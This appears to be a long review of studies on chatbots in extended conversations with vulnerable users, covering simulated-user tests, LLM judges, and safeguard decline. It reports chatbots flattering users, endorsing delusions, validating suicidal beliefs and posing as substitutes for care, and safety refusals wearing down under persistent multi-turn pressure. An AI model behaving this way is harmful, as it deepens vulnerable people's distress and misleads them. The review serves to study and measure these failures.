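Repetition and mirroring mainly predict that a theme will persist. If the picnic planner mentions rain in a third of her messages and the chatbot only matches her, rain will keep coming up, but the matching won't raise its share above a third. The ceiling in Xu's experiment and the steady rates in Blevins's conversations both fit this. The theme grows only if the chatbot or the user adds to it, for example if the chatbot thinks of new ways for rain to ruin the picnic, or if the user takes the chatbot's repetition as encouragement and goes further.

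Sycophancy can strengthen a user's conviction even when the chatbot's behaviour never changes. In Chandra's model, the chatbot flatters at the same rate in every round, and the user grows more convinced because she counts each reply as new evidence. A researcher who looked only for increasing agreement in the chatbot's replies could miss this. Character drift can make the replies more extreme, but it seems to need steady emotional or probing messages from the user.

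Some newer models resist these effects better. Of the five models Jain and colleagues studied, only GPT 5.1 showed no significant change in agreement with either the user's conversations or a memory profile. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran 20-turn conversations about conspiracies, delusions and pseudoscience with a simulated user. On the ChatGPT website, GPT-4o produced three times as much harmful behaviour per turn as GPT-5. This behaviour included praise, escalation and support for delusions. GPT-5 still flattered the user and rarely disagreed.

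Recent models can still do badly, though. Gemini 3.8 Flash, released in September 2026, had the highest failure rate that Pulipaka and colleagues report. Results for a single model may also vary with the interface and over time. Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4o behaved nearly twice as badly through the interface that programmers use as it did on the website. When they tested the same model through that interface two months apart, its behaviour had completely reversed.

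## Simulated conversations with vulnerable users

When a simulated user talks to a chatbot, each side's messages affect the other's replies, so mirroring, agreement and chatbot self-influence can act together, as they would in real use. Researchers can also go back to any point, change one message and continue from there. However, a theme may grow because of the simulated user's own instructions or tendencies rather than anything the chatbot does.

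### Thirty kinds of user and nine chatbots

Weilnhammer and colleagues call their test SIM-VAIL. VAIL stands for "vulnerability-amplifying interaction loop", in which a reply that would help most people instead reinforces the thinking behind a particular person's illness. For example, reassurance calms a nervous traveller, but someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) may need more of it an hour later.

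The researchers combined five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, OCD and insecure attachment) with six aims to create 30 simulated users. Each user tried to get the chatbot to do one of six things: confirm a belief, approve a risky plan, give reassurance that lets the user avoid something, become the user's main support, play down the user's symptoms, or treat the user's suffering as admirable. Each user talked to each of nine chatbots three times, for a total of 810 conversations of up to ten turns. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the users, with instructions to pursue each user's aim without stating it and to plan messages that were likely to draw out an unsafe reply.

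An LLM judge, Claude Opus 4.5, scored each whole conversation from 1 to 10 on 13 aspects of mental-health risk. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored each turn separately, without seeing the earlier ones. The main score measures "concerning behaviour", from 1 (none) to 10 (clearly harmful).

To check the turn scores, 27 doctors rated 375 of the exchanges. The judge agreed with the doctors about as well as they agreed with each other, but that agreement was moderate, so only averages over many conversations deserve much trust. None of the ten doctors who gave a specialty was a psychiatrist. A psychiatrist who had helped design the study scored a third of the conversations, each as a whole, and his scores were closer to the judge's (intraclass correlation of 0.73).

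The chatbots differed widely. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average score for concerning behaviour, 1.02, followed by GPT-5 at 3.02, and Grok 4 had the highest. Newer models did better than older ones from the same company, except for Grok. Because Anthropic's models had played the user and the judge, the researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 again with GPT-5 in both roles. Its score rose to 1.9, which was still the lowest. All nine chatbots are now at least one generation behind.

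Scores were highest for simulated users with psychosis or mania and lowest for those with OCD. Psychologically healthy simulated users with the same six aims received less concerning replies, which suggests that vulnerability mattered as well as the aim. However, healthy users also give a chatbot less to mishandle, since they express no delusions for it to reinforce.

### The rise over ten turns

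Concerning behaviour increased as the conversations went on, most steeply for mania and psychosis. A clustering program sorted the conversations into four types of trajectory:

- low risk, where the score hardly rose
- gradual escalation, where it built up turn by turn
- early escalation, where it rose after the first turn and stayed high
- recovery, where it rose and then fell

The types overlap a good deal, so they are convenient descriptions more than distinct kinds of conversation. On a measure of how cleanly the types separate, where 1 is perfect, a division into four types scored 0.32 and a division into three scored 0.31.

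The rule for ending conversations makes the rise in scores harder to interpret. The simulated user could stop once it judged that the chatbot had failed, and most conversations ended before the tenth turn. The researchers then copied each conversation's last score forward to turn ten so that all conversations had the same length. This can produce a rising curve even if the chatbot's behavior never changes. Suppose each reply has a one-in-eight chance of being harmful at any turn. If each conversation stops at its first harmful reply and keeps that score, about 13% of conversations will have a high score at turn one and 74% at turn ten.

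The statistical test for the rise seems to include copied scores too, because its 7,289 degrees of freedom exceed the 6,329 turns the simulations produced. As a check, Weilnhammer and colleagues continued 766 of the conversations to the full ten turns. The average score for a whole conversation rose by only 0.23 points, and 83.5% of conversations kept their trajectory type. The trajectory types therefore do not depend much on the copying, but the steepness of the original curve is less certain.

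The simulated user was instructed to draw out an unsafe reply, so the rise may also reflect growing pressure from that user, as in the tests by Pulipaka and colleagues.

### Changing one message and continuing

The study's branching experiments avoid these problems. Within a conversation, the researchers found the first reply that scored at least 7 and was followed by another turn. They then compared how the conversation continued with and without a change at that point.

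Suppose a woman who has been sleeping two hours a night writes that she will put all her savings into a bakery tomorrow, and the chatbot calls her a visionary. In one experiment, a model rewrote the user's message to be calmer, so the woman might instead wonder whether to wait a week. The chatbot then answered the calmer message and answered the original again. The second answer to the original was needed for comparison, because a reply selected for being unusually bad will often be milder on a second attempt even when the message is unchanged.

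In the other experiment, a model rewrote the chatbot's reply and left the user's message unchanged. The new reply might share her enthusiasm and suggest that she sleep and talk to someone before spending anything, instead of calling her a visionary. Both versions of the conversation then continued for five more turns, with the same chatbot and the same instructions for the simulated user.

The published results cover 482 conversations, although the methods section counts 518 as eligible. A calmer user message made the chatbot's next reply much less concerning. A safer chatbot reply lowered the scores of later replies by an average of 0.41 points over the five turns, with no clear sign that the effect was fading. Calming the user affected the next reply about four times as much as correcting the chatbot did, judging by the test statistics, which compare each effect with how much it varied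 between conversations.

The branching experiment is stronger evidence of cause and effect than a rising curve. A curve can rise because of the stopping rule, because the simulated user pushes harder, or because that user's profile would have led to a harmful conversation anyway. These factors are the same in both versions of the branching experiment, which differ at first by a single reply.

The effect is small, though. If later replies would have averaged 7, a safer reply brought them down to about 6.6. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 were two points apart on the whole-conversation score, so the choice of chatbot mattered far more than one good reply. The effect may be small partly because the simulated user, following its instructions, kept trying to draw out a failure after the safer reply. A real person might have calmed down, in which case the experiment would understate the benefit.

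The experiment also cannot separate two ways a bad reply could affect later ones. The chatbot may stay consistent with its own earlier words, or the user may become more extreme and prompt worse replies. Researchers could tell these apart by keeping the user's later messages identical in both versions. The experiment shows that a harmful reply makes a chatbot's later replies slightly more harmful, but not that the user's theme grew.

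### Users modelled on Reddit posts

Shimgekar and colleagues measured the user's side of the conversation. From Reddit posts made in April 2019, they selected 1,166 people who posted often in forums about experiences such as paranoia, hearing voices and feeling unreal. The comparison group came from forums about subjects such as engineering, physics, home repairs and cooking. A small model, GPT-5-nano, read five of a person's posts and wrote short messages in the same style to GPT-5, Llama-8B or Qwen-8B. The paper reports 34 turns per conversation, which seems to mean 17 user messages and 17 replies, as in its samples.

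The researchers used propensity score matching to make the groups more alike. A statistical model estimated how likely each person was to belong to the delusion-forum group, based on how much they posted, the kinds of words they used and what they wrote about. The researchers then compared people with similar estimates, which reduced the average difference between the groups from 0.30 to 0.10 standard deviations.

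DelusionScore measures, from 0 to 1, how closely a message resembles posts from the delusion-related forums. To build it, the researchers used software to turn each of 3,000 posts, half from each kind of forum, into a list of 384 numbers representing its meaning. A classifier then learned which patterns of numbers were typical of each kind, and it correctly classified about 93% of posts it had not seen. The researchers scored the simulated users' messages but not the chatbots' replies.

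| Chatbot | Delusion-forum users, average score | Change per turn | Comparison users, average score | Change per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.75 | +0.021 | 0.37 | −0.013 |
| Llama-8B | 0.72 | +0.018 | 0.38 | −0.014 |
| Qwen-8B | 0.74 | +0.020 | 0.37 | −0.012 |

If the change is per user message, a delusion-forum user talking to GPT-5 would rise from about 0.58 to 0.92 over 17 messages, while a comparison user would fall from about 0.47 to 0.27. The increase was largest when users questioned whether reality was real.

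In one sample conversation, a simulated user describes an imagined café that feels more real than her life. GPT-5 says that it sounds like memory rather than fantasy, and later that the café feels "deeply, unmistakably real". Her score rises from 0.42 to 0.90. The chatbot endorses the idea, and the user's language becomes more certain.

The comparison between the groups is much less convincing because they talk about different things. In a sample from the comparison group, the remark that someone "got himself a fat paycheck" scores 0.45, slightly more than the café user's first message. When the conversation turns to pricing and discounts, the score falls as low as 0.04 because the messages look more like posts from a technical forum, not because anyone has become less deluded. Matching cannot fully solve this, since the subjects people wrote about define the two groups. Shimgekar and colleagues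 acknowledge that some of the difference may be due to topic.

The rise is also less consistent than it looks in the table. Without matching, the delusion-forum users' scores barely changed with GPT-5 (−0.001 per turn) and rose by 0.014 per turn with Llama and 0.004 with Qwen. This is puzzling because the paper reports the same number of delusion-forum users before and after matching, so matching should mainly have affected the comparison group.

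### Telling the chatbot the score

In another set of conversations, the software gave the chatbot the "delusion score" of the user's latest message and asked it to respond accordingly. The delusion-forum users' scores now fell, by 0.019 per turn with GPT-5 and Llama and by 0.017 with Qwen. In the café example, the chatbot explained that an image can start to feel like a memory after someone has thought of it many times. By the end, the user wrote that the idea was "not nearly as strong", and her score was 0.21.

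This comparison is the study's best evidence that a chatbot's replies matter, because the simulated users came from the same group in both conditions, and whether they escalated depended on what the chatbot wrote. But it does not establish how far an ordinary chatbot amplifies delusional language, because the ordinary chatbot may have raised the scores, the informed one may have lowered them, or both.

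It is also unclear whether the number itself helped. The words "delusion score" indicate what the chatbot should look for, and they might work just as well with a random number. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) tested several related prompts. Models endorsed delusions less when they first assessed whether the user was deluded and were given advice on how to respond, but not when they first assessed the user's distress. Naming the problem therefore seems to matter, although the models that most needed this help were also unreliable at recognising delusions.

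Aquilina and colleagues created two versions of each of 30 simulated users, with the same background, opening messages and planned level of distress, but made only one version delusional. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 endorsed delusions to some degree in fewer than 5% of replies, Llama 3.3 70B in 41%, and three smaller open models in 53 to 61%. The weaker models were also much less likely to suggest help for the same distress when the user was delusional. Because the users' distress followed a fixed schedule, the study doesn't measure how the replies affect users.

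### Trusting users and fixed scripts

In Spiral-Bench, a test by the independent researcher Sam Paech, the model Kimi K2 is told to play a curious, trusting "seeker" who follows the chatbot's lead in 30 conversations of 20 turns. GPT-5 scores the chatbot's replies for behaviour such as disagreement, escalation and support for delusions, and higher scores are safer. According to The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking*, the first results in 2025 ranged from 22.4 for a version of DeepSeek-R1 to more than 86 for GPT-5 and o3.

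Kirgis and colleagues, who include Paech, used 14 of the opening messages to audit ChatGPT. They ran each one with GPT-4o and GPT-5, both on the ChatGPT website and through the API, for a total of 56 conversations. On the website, research assistants pasted in the simulated user's messages by hand and graded each reply. GPT-4o and GPT-5 reinforced delusions and escalated to a similar degree in the first few turns but differed widely in the second half of the conversations, so a five-turn test could have missed most of the difference.

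Kimi K2, which plays the user, is instructed to be "willingly led" into delusional thinking but not to be the main instigator. This tests whether a chatbot leads users into delusion better than SIM-VAIL does, because SIM-VAIL's simulated users push for a failure. It can't show how many real people would follow the chatbot, because the simulated user was told to follow. The study also had only 14 conversations for each combination of model and interface, and the two human graders' scores for individual behaviours correlated at just 0.41.

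At the other extreme, the simulated user can follow a script and ignore the chatbot's replies. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) started from 18 reported cases of harm involving addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis or suicide. GPT-5 expanded these into 2,160 scenarios with users of different ages, sexes and incomes, and wrote all the users' messages in advance so that each user gradually got worse. Four models then replied to the messages, and GPT-5-mini judged whether each reply improved the situation, worsened it or made no difference.

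It rated 37% of the replies as making things worse, but the rate varied widely between models and was over half for one made for role-play. The replies tended to get better as the crisis deepened, in contrast to the rising harm in SIM-VAIL. Excluding neutral replies, 52% were helpful at the earliest stage and 65% at the fourth. The figure fell to 49% at the fifth stage, which only the homicide scenarios had. An open crisis may be easier for a model to recognise than an early hint, and these scripted users did not adapt their messages to find the model's weak points.

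A fixed script sends every model the same messages, and *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) therefore criticises simulated users that adapt to the chatbot's replies as less controlled. But a scripted user gets worse whatever the chatbot writes, so researchers cannot use a script to tell whether the chatbot made her worse.

The judge in the 2,160-scenario study also saw each reply without the conversation before it, so it could not detect when a chatbot gave the same reassurance for the tenth time or questioned a belief it had just agreed with. The judge did see a description of the scenario, including the harmful chatbot behaviour and bad outcome it was based on, which may have made the judge more likely to find harm. SIM-VAIL also scores each turn without the history, but it scores the whole conversation separately.

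### When the simulated user changes

A model can also stop showing the traits of the person it is playing. In *Stable Personas* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026), models played people with different degrees of attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder in 18-turn conversations. When asked, the models described their characters consistently throughout, but the traits tended to fade from what they wrote. Earlier work cited in *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026) found that characters with mental-health problems were the hardest to keep consistent.

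If a fear would otherwise fade during a conversation, a chatbot that amplifies it may only keep it level, so a flat trajectory can hide amplification. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) tested five ways of reminding a model of its character. All of them slowed the drift, but none stopped it. The best one, which corrected specific behaviours, slowed the later decline by 87%.

In pilot tests for *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026), some simulated users became hostile at once, while others stayed emotionally flat. The researchers therefore prescribed how the user's emotions should develop from turn to turn. This makes the conversations more believable, but the escalation in the user's emotions then comes from the researchers' plan and is not evidence against the chatbot.

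Results can also depend on which model plays the user. In *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?*, Yan, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) gave simulated users various traits and measured how often they treated a chatbot as having a mind. Making the user anxious about attachment raised that rate by 2 percentage points when one model played the user and by 24 when another did. Hua reports a similar problem in *AI Induced Psychosis* (2025), where Claude 4 Sonnet did well with his simulated users but poorly on Spiral-Bench.

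The doctors in the SIM-VAIL study judged 80% of the simulated messages broadly plausible or better, but they saw one exchange at a time, and a series of plausible messages may still add up to an unlikely conversation. In Kirgis's audit, a simulated user agreed to call a crisis line, then described riding in an ambulance and arriving at hospital while apparently still typing to ChatGPT. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with real ones in conversations about practical tasks. The simulated users tended not to reproduce the friction that real people cause, which could make a chatbot look better than it is.

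### How to separate the chatbot from the simulator

The same simulated user should also talk to a chatbot that does not reinforce the theme, to separate an ordinary chatbot's influence from drift in the simulator. This second chatbot's replies would stay on the subject and be about as long as the ordinary chatbot's, but would neither support nor dispute the user's belief. The simulated user could also write a series of diary entries without replies. Everything else, including the opening message and the user's instructions, would stay the same.

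Suppose the user's score rises by 0.30 with the ordinary chatbot and by 0.20 with the neutral one. Most of the rise then comes from the simulator, and the ordinary chatbot adds 0.10. If the score instead stays level with the ordinary chatbot and falls by 0.10 with the neutral one, the ordinary chatbot has still added 0.10, even though the score did not rise. The neutral replies would need checking, because ignoring a direct question could upset the user and make the ordinary chatbot look better by comparison.

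Researchers should also vary the simulated users, giving only some of them instructions to escalate and using several models to play them. Yan and colleagues come close to this design. They paired users who had different traits with neutral, supportive and sycophantic chatbots, and used several models in each role. To check whether a longer prompt alone changed the result, they also gave some users an extra paragraph of neutral description, which made almost no difference.

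In one study, a sycophantic chatbot described itself as having a mind far more often, but the simulated users did not treat it as having one any more often. A chatbot's replies can therefore change a lot without changing the user's messages, so a study of amplification has to score both.

None of the studies of delusion or mental-health risk described here includes a neutral chatbot. SIM-VAIL's branching experiment and the prompts with a delusion score keep the simulated user's instructions the same, but they compare a worse reply with a better one, so they don't show how an ordinary chatbot compares with a neutral listener. *DelusionEval* (2026) uses no simulated users and instead gives models 589 conversation histories from 18 real people who reported psychological harm. Because the histories are fixed, this method can test what a model would write next but not how the person would have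 answered.

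## Tests of whether safeguards last

Suppose a student asks a chatbot for a week of cheap dinners and mentions that she hardly sleeps, has stopped going to lectures and no longer answers her friends. The chatbot writes a good meal plan and ignores the rest. It has failed to contain the theme, because it missed a warning sign that a friend might have noticed. But it has not amplified the theme, because a cookery book would have left her in the same position. It could amplify the theme if it told her that her friends would never understand her and that she was right to avoid them.

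Many tests of long conversations check for missed warnings, absent referrals and broken rules, not for growth of harmful themes in the user's messages. They are still relevant to amplification because, if safety training has less influence on a chatbot's replies late in a conversation, mirroring and agreement may have more.

### What the companies report

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published the month the Raines sued, acknowledges that ChatGPT's safeguards work best in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. In its example, ChatGPT points a user to a suicide hotline when he first mentions suicidal intent, but many messages later gives an answer that breaks its rules. The model doesn't change during a conversation, so "degrade" presumably means that its safety training has less effect on its replies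 as the text gets longer.

Two months later, OpenAI estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in long conversations it had chosen because they were likely to cause failures. Its published comparison covers requests for self-harm or suicide instructions. Refusing such requests is essential, but a chatbot could refuse them all and still ignore the student's remarks about sleep and friends.

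*Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that in long test conversations where the risk became clear only over time, safe responses improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. OpenAI gives no starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%.

The same announcement describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier warning signs that ChatGPT can use in later conversations. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns. They work like a memory feature meant to make the chatbot more careful. In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without them, which suggests that the notes did not intrude much.

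The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's report on the safety tests of a model it released in September, includes tests on conversations about self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals the danger. OpenAI reports significant gains on all of these tests. OpenAI built the tests from difficult cases, so the scores do not show how often ChatGPT fails in ordinary use.

Anthropic's recent results are less steady, and its newer models have not always been safer in long conversations. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had become worse in some ways at responding to discussions of suicide and self-harm. It dealt with this largely by changing the system prompt on its own website, which would not protect people who use the same models through another company's app. In more general multi-turn tests, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 behaved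 much like Opus 4.8 and that Mythos 5.1 did about as well as Mythos 5.

### Five warning signs, together or spread out

Warning signs are usually further apart in a long conversation than in a short one. In *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026) kept the length the same and changed only the spacing of the signs. They wrote 21 everyday messages from a young person who wants help with things like answering a friend and cooking with pasta and an egg. They added five remarks that suggest depression, psychosis or domestic abuse, depending on the version. In the depression version, the user mentions withdrawing from people, trouble concentrating, poor appetite, low motivation and poor sleep.

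Each test conversation includes five remarks that are worrying together, though none describes a crisis on its own. In half of the conversations, all five come in the last message, and in the other half, one comes in every fifth message, starting with the first. Peart and colleagues wrote mild, medium and strong versions of the remarks for each of three subjects, which made nine scenarios.

Three community mental-health support workers in London helped to design the study. Two of them decided how protective the chatbot's reply to the last message should be, on a scale with five levels:

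- ignoring the distress
- expressing sympathy only
- gently suggesting support
- firmly telling the user to seek support
- dealing with the user's safety before the task

The support workers expected at least a gentle suggestion in every scenario and more than that in eight of the nine. They agreed in 15 of 18 cases, and the researchers used the lower expectation in the other three. Spreading out the remarks barely changed what the support workers expected, but it greatly changed how most of the chatbots responded.

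| Model | Met the standard, remarks together | Met the standard, remarks spread out | Suggested support, remarks together | Suggested support, remarks spread out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% | 100% | 71% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% | 96% | 31% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% | 100% | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% | 94% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% | 100% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% | 100% | 99% |

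The tests covered more than 7,400 conversations, so chance is not a plausible explanation for these differences. The models failed in different ways. GPT-5.5 still suggested support in 71% of the conversations with scattered remarks, so it mostly gave weaker help than the support workers wanted. Grok 4.3 completely ignored the distress in 57% of those conversations, compared with 1% when the remarks came together.

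The 3% figures probably make the chatbots look worse than they were over the whole conversation, because Peart and colleagues scored only the reply to the last message. A chatbot that urged the user to see a doctor at turn 16 but only answered her question at turn 21 would count as a failure. To pass, it would have to raise the subject again, and a chatbot that did so after every remark would come close to dwelling on the theme. The user's messages are also scripted, so she never takes up an offer to talk.

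The LLM judge was Claude Sonnet 4.6, made by the same company as the two best models. This connection seems unlikely to explain their lead, since the judge answered specific questions and had to quote words from the reply to support each "yes". The first author also scored 80 replies without knowing how the remarks were spaced, and agreed closely with the judge (a weighted kappa of 0.93). A more important limit is that the researchers tested the models without system prompts or extra safeguards such as OpenAI's safety summaries, so people using the companies' own apps may get better protection.

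Peart and colleagues suggest that company guidelines may explain some of the gap between models. In its guidelines, Anthropic asks Claude to offer information that users would want even if they haven't asked for it. OpenAI tells its models in the Model Spec not to override what the user has requested, so someone who asks for a recipe might get only a recipe. Researchers could test this explanation by giving one model each set of instructions in turn. Another possibility is that developers concentrate on open statements of suicidal intent, which some laws require chatbots to answer and which are easier to write rules about than five passing remarks.

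Services staffed by people also miss scattered signs. Peart and colleagues cite an analysis of 1,538 people who died by suicide within a year of contact with mental-health services. Staff had judged 88% of them to be at low or no immediate risk at the last contact. Suicide is hard to predict, so many of those judgements may have been reasonable at the time. The support workers' standard is their view of a good reply, which busy professionals may not always meet themselves.

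### Longer conversations and persistent pressure

Both versions of Peart's conversation have 21 turns, so the study cannot measure the effect of length. Peart and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that comes closer to measuring it, in which Kalinich and colleagues inserted statements with or without suicidal thoughts into real therapy transcripts after 0 to 200 turns. Models flagged the suicidal thoughts less reliably when these came later in a conversation, even though nobody was pressing the models to break a rule.

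In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) told a model to play a user who keeps pursuing a single harmful request, and had it talk to another copy of the same model. The request was either for specialised medical advice that should come from a clinician or for dangerous information about weapons. Another model, Llama Guard 4, classified every message as safe or unsafe.

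Depending on the model and the request, 85 to 100% of first replies were safe, compared with 38 to 61% of sixth replies and 15 to 44% of 51st replies. Salmani and Lewis call these points depths 1, 11 and 101 because they count messages from both sides. Averaged over the three models and two requests, the share of safe replies fell by 47 percentage points between the first reply and the sixth, and by another 19 points by the 51st. A test that stopped at the sixth reply would have shown most of the decline, but not its full extent.

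The user's messages generally became safer during the same conversations. After a depth of 30 to 40, Llama Guard rated about half or more of them as safe for much of the remaining conversation, while the chatbot's replies kept getting worse. If each reply depended only on the latest message, safer messages should have led to safer replies. The chatbot therefore seems to have been responding to earlier parts of the conversation, including the user's demands and its own concessions.

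Another possible explanation is that Llama Guard rated some follow-up messages as safe even though they kept pressuring the chatbot. For example, "Can you say more about the second step?" looks harmless in isolation, but it continues whatever request came before it. Even if the conversation history is responsible, the experiment cannot separate the effect of the user's demands from the effect of the chatbot's own earlier replies. SIM-VAIL's branching experiment is more direct evidence that earlier replies matter, because one safer reply made later replies slightly safer.

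Salmani and Lewis ran 2,500 long conversations for each combination of model and request, so the decline does not come from a few unusual conversations. But they tested only three open models, all much less capable than today's best, with two requests and one classifier. Neither request concerned suicide, and someone who demands forbidden information 50 times is very different from a student who mentions that she cannot sleep. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is better than its earlier models at resisting attackers who adapt over several turns. Salmani and Lewis's experiment is good evidence that safe behaviour can gradually weaken under pressure, but not that it does so in most emotional conversations.

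### Recognising danger without referring the user

In research reported in TIME, chatbots were good at spotting users' distress but frequently failed to refer them to support resources (Nix, 2026, *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*).

In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) found an especially large gap in companion apps, which offer users a friend, partner or other character to talk to. They ran 960 conversations of 20 turns with two companion apps (Character.AI and Replika) and four general-purpose chatbots. A language model played six people, from teenagers to an elderly widow, who either had suicidal thoughts or were planning suicide. GPT-5.4 labelled each reply for seven protective behaviours and nine harmful ones, such as glorifying suicide or taking the place of professional care.

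| Chatbot | Conversations with at least five instances of harmful behaviour |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, "therapist" character | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, "bully" character | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, "best friend" character | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

The companion apps often listened without judging, so a user might have found them kind, but they scored 5.4% for covering crisis referrals, compared with 82.9% for the general-purpose chatbots. Grok 4.3 adequately recognised the danger in 85% of conversations but behaved harmfully at least five times in 82.5%. A test that rewarded only warmth or recognition of danger would have missed much of the problem.

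The companion apps did more than fail to contain harmful themes; they sometimes endorsed them. When the user was planning suicide, the apps validated harmful beliefs an average of 2.73 times per conversation, up from 1.91 when he only had suicidal thoughts. They also presented themselves as a substitute for professional care 5.77 times, up from 2.02, which makes outside help seem less necessary. The study does not establish amplification, however, because it has no neutral chatbot for comparison.

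These increases come from comparing separate conversations about suicidal thoughts and suicide planning, so they show how a chatbot responds to more serious danger, not that its safeguards wore out. Some chatbots did better in the more serious conversations. GPT-5.5's rate of repeated harmful behaviour fell from 23.3% to 10.0%, while Grok 4.3's rose from 65% to 100%. The judge may also have identified harm more easily when the user's plans were explicit. Six experts reviewed the definitions of the behaviours, which is a weaker check than having them score the conversations.

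Omissions were also the main problem in a smaller set of conversations that Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) used to check the VERA-MH test in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*. They simulated 90 conversations of up to 20 turns with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. In half of them, according to the LLM judge, the chatbot did not clarify whether the user was suicidal or unsafe. In 23%, its main failure in guiding the user to human care was that it did not both offer mental-health resources and encourage the user to contact someone they trusted. It shared information about possible suicide methods in two conversations.

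These referral figures are not directly comparable. Liao's simulated users all had suicidal thoughts or plans, while some of Bentley's had no suicidal thoughts. The studies also tested different chatbots, and Bentley's judge required more than a phone number. Still, both studies found that a chatbot can hold a supportive conversation but leave out the help a person needs.

### Flattery and false intimacy in later turns

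*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested for subtler behaviours, including flattery, going along with doubtful claims and offering the chatbot in place of human company. Few of these would count as a safety failure in a single reply, but over many replies they could make a user more attached or more certain. The researchers took 969 opening messages from real ChatGPT conversations, rewrote about two-thirds of them, and checked the replies of 26 models against nine rules.

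On opening messages, Grok 4.7 broke the rules least often, in 13.8% of checks, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 19.2%. Huang and colleagues then tested 16 models on 229 real conversations of two to five turns. In these, Grok 4.7 broke the rules in 20.1% of checks and GPT-6 Astra in 24.0%. Every model they tested both ways broke at least one rule in a larger share of conversations than of opening messages.

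The method of counting could produce the whole increase in failures, even if the models did not get worse as the conversations went on. In the longer conversations, a check counts as a failure if any reply breaks the rule, so a model has several chances to fail. If Grok 4.7 broke a rule in 13.8% of its replies and each reply were independent, it would break that rule at least once in about 26% of conversations with two replies, which is more than the 20.1% that Huang and colleagues found.

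Replies in the same conversation are not really independent, and the two sets of conversations also differ. The researchers chose the longer ones because ChatGPT had broken a rule in a later turn but not in the first. They also gave each model ChatGPT's original replies as the conversation history, so a model never had to continue from its own earlier flattery. The test shows that the models continue to break these rules in later turns, but it is not designed to detect a steady decline.

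### What counts as success

The tests seem to contradict one another until one looks at what a chatbot has to do to pass.

| Test | What counts as success |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's safety benchmarks | The reply does not break OpenAI's safety policies |
| Peart and colleagues | The last reply is at least as protective as both support workers expected |
| Salmani and Lewis | Llama Guard labels the reply as safe |
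| Liao and colleagues | The conversation contains no harmful behaviour |
| Bentley and colleagues | The chatbot follows best practice on five aspects of suicide safety |
| Huang and colleagues | The chatbot does not break the rules on flattery, intimacy and similar behaviours |

GPT-5.5 was among the safest chatbots in Liao's study, where simulated users expressed suicidal thoughts or plans. In Peart's study, where the user wanted help with everyday tasks, it met the support workers' standard in only 3% of conversations with scattered remarks. GPT-5.5 may respond well to clear danger and poorly to hints, which would explain both results. Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) similarly found that earlier chatbots had improved at handling explicit suicide content, but still rated the overall risk to teenagers seeking mental-health support as unacceptable.

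A meal plan that ignores the student's distress would fail Peart's test, but Llama Guard would probably label it as safe. In Liao's study, a conversation passes if the judge finds no harmful behaviour, even if the chatbot does nothing helpful. A chatbot can therefore score well on such a test by not adding to a harmful theme, while doing little to contain it. The score is useful for judging amplification but is a poor guide to whether a person in danger would get help.

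Many long conversations can contain an unsafe reply even if a chatbot's safeguards never weaken. If each reply has a 99% chance of being safe and failures occur independently, only 37% of conversations with 100 replies will contain no unsafe reply. To find out whether safeguards weaken, researchers therefore have to compare the failure rate per reply early and late in the conversation. They also need the failure rate per conversation to find out how many users are exposed to a failure.

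### Why clinicians disagree

Most of these tests depend on someone's judgement of what makes a good reply. Six clinicians rated Bentley's 90 conversations, and all six worked for Spring Health, the mental-health company that developed VERA-MH. Three of them scored each conversation on VERA-MH's five criteria, which include whether the chatbot was supportive and whether it kept to the limits of what an AI should do. Their agreement was 0.77 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and all three gave the same rating about 75% of the time.

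That agreement is better than it may sound. OpenAI's clinicians agreed 71 to 77% of the time, but they chose between only two ratings, and two people guessing at random would agree half the time if both ratings were equally common. Corrected for chance on that assumption, OpenAI's figures would be about 0.42 to 0.54. Bentley's clinicians had trained together, received feedback during the study and used a form with 30 specific items, all of which would make their ratings more alike.

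In the most common kind of disagreement, one clinician rated the chatbot's behaviour as best practice and another rated it as potentially very harmful. The scoring rules may be partly responsible. The most serious fault determines the rating, so clinicians who agree about almost everything else in a conversation can still give opposite ratings. Suppose the user hints at suicide and the chatbot asks, "Are you doing okay right now?" One clinician may accept this as a question about safety and give the highest rating. Another may think it too vague, count it as a failure to ask, and give the lowest.

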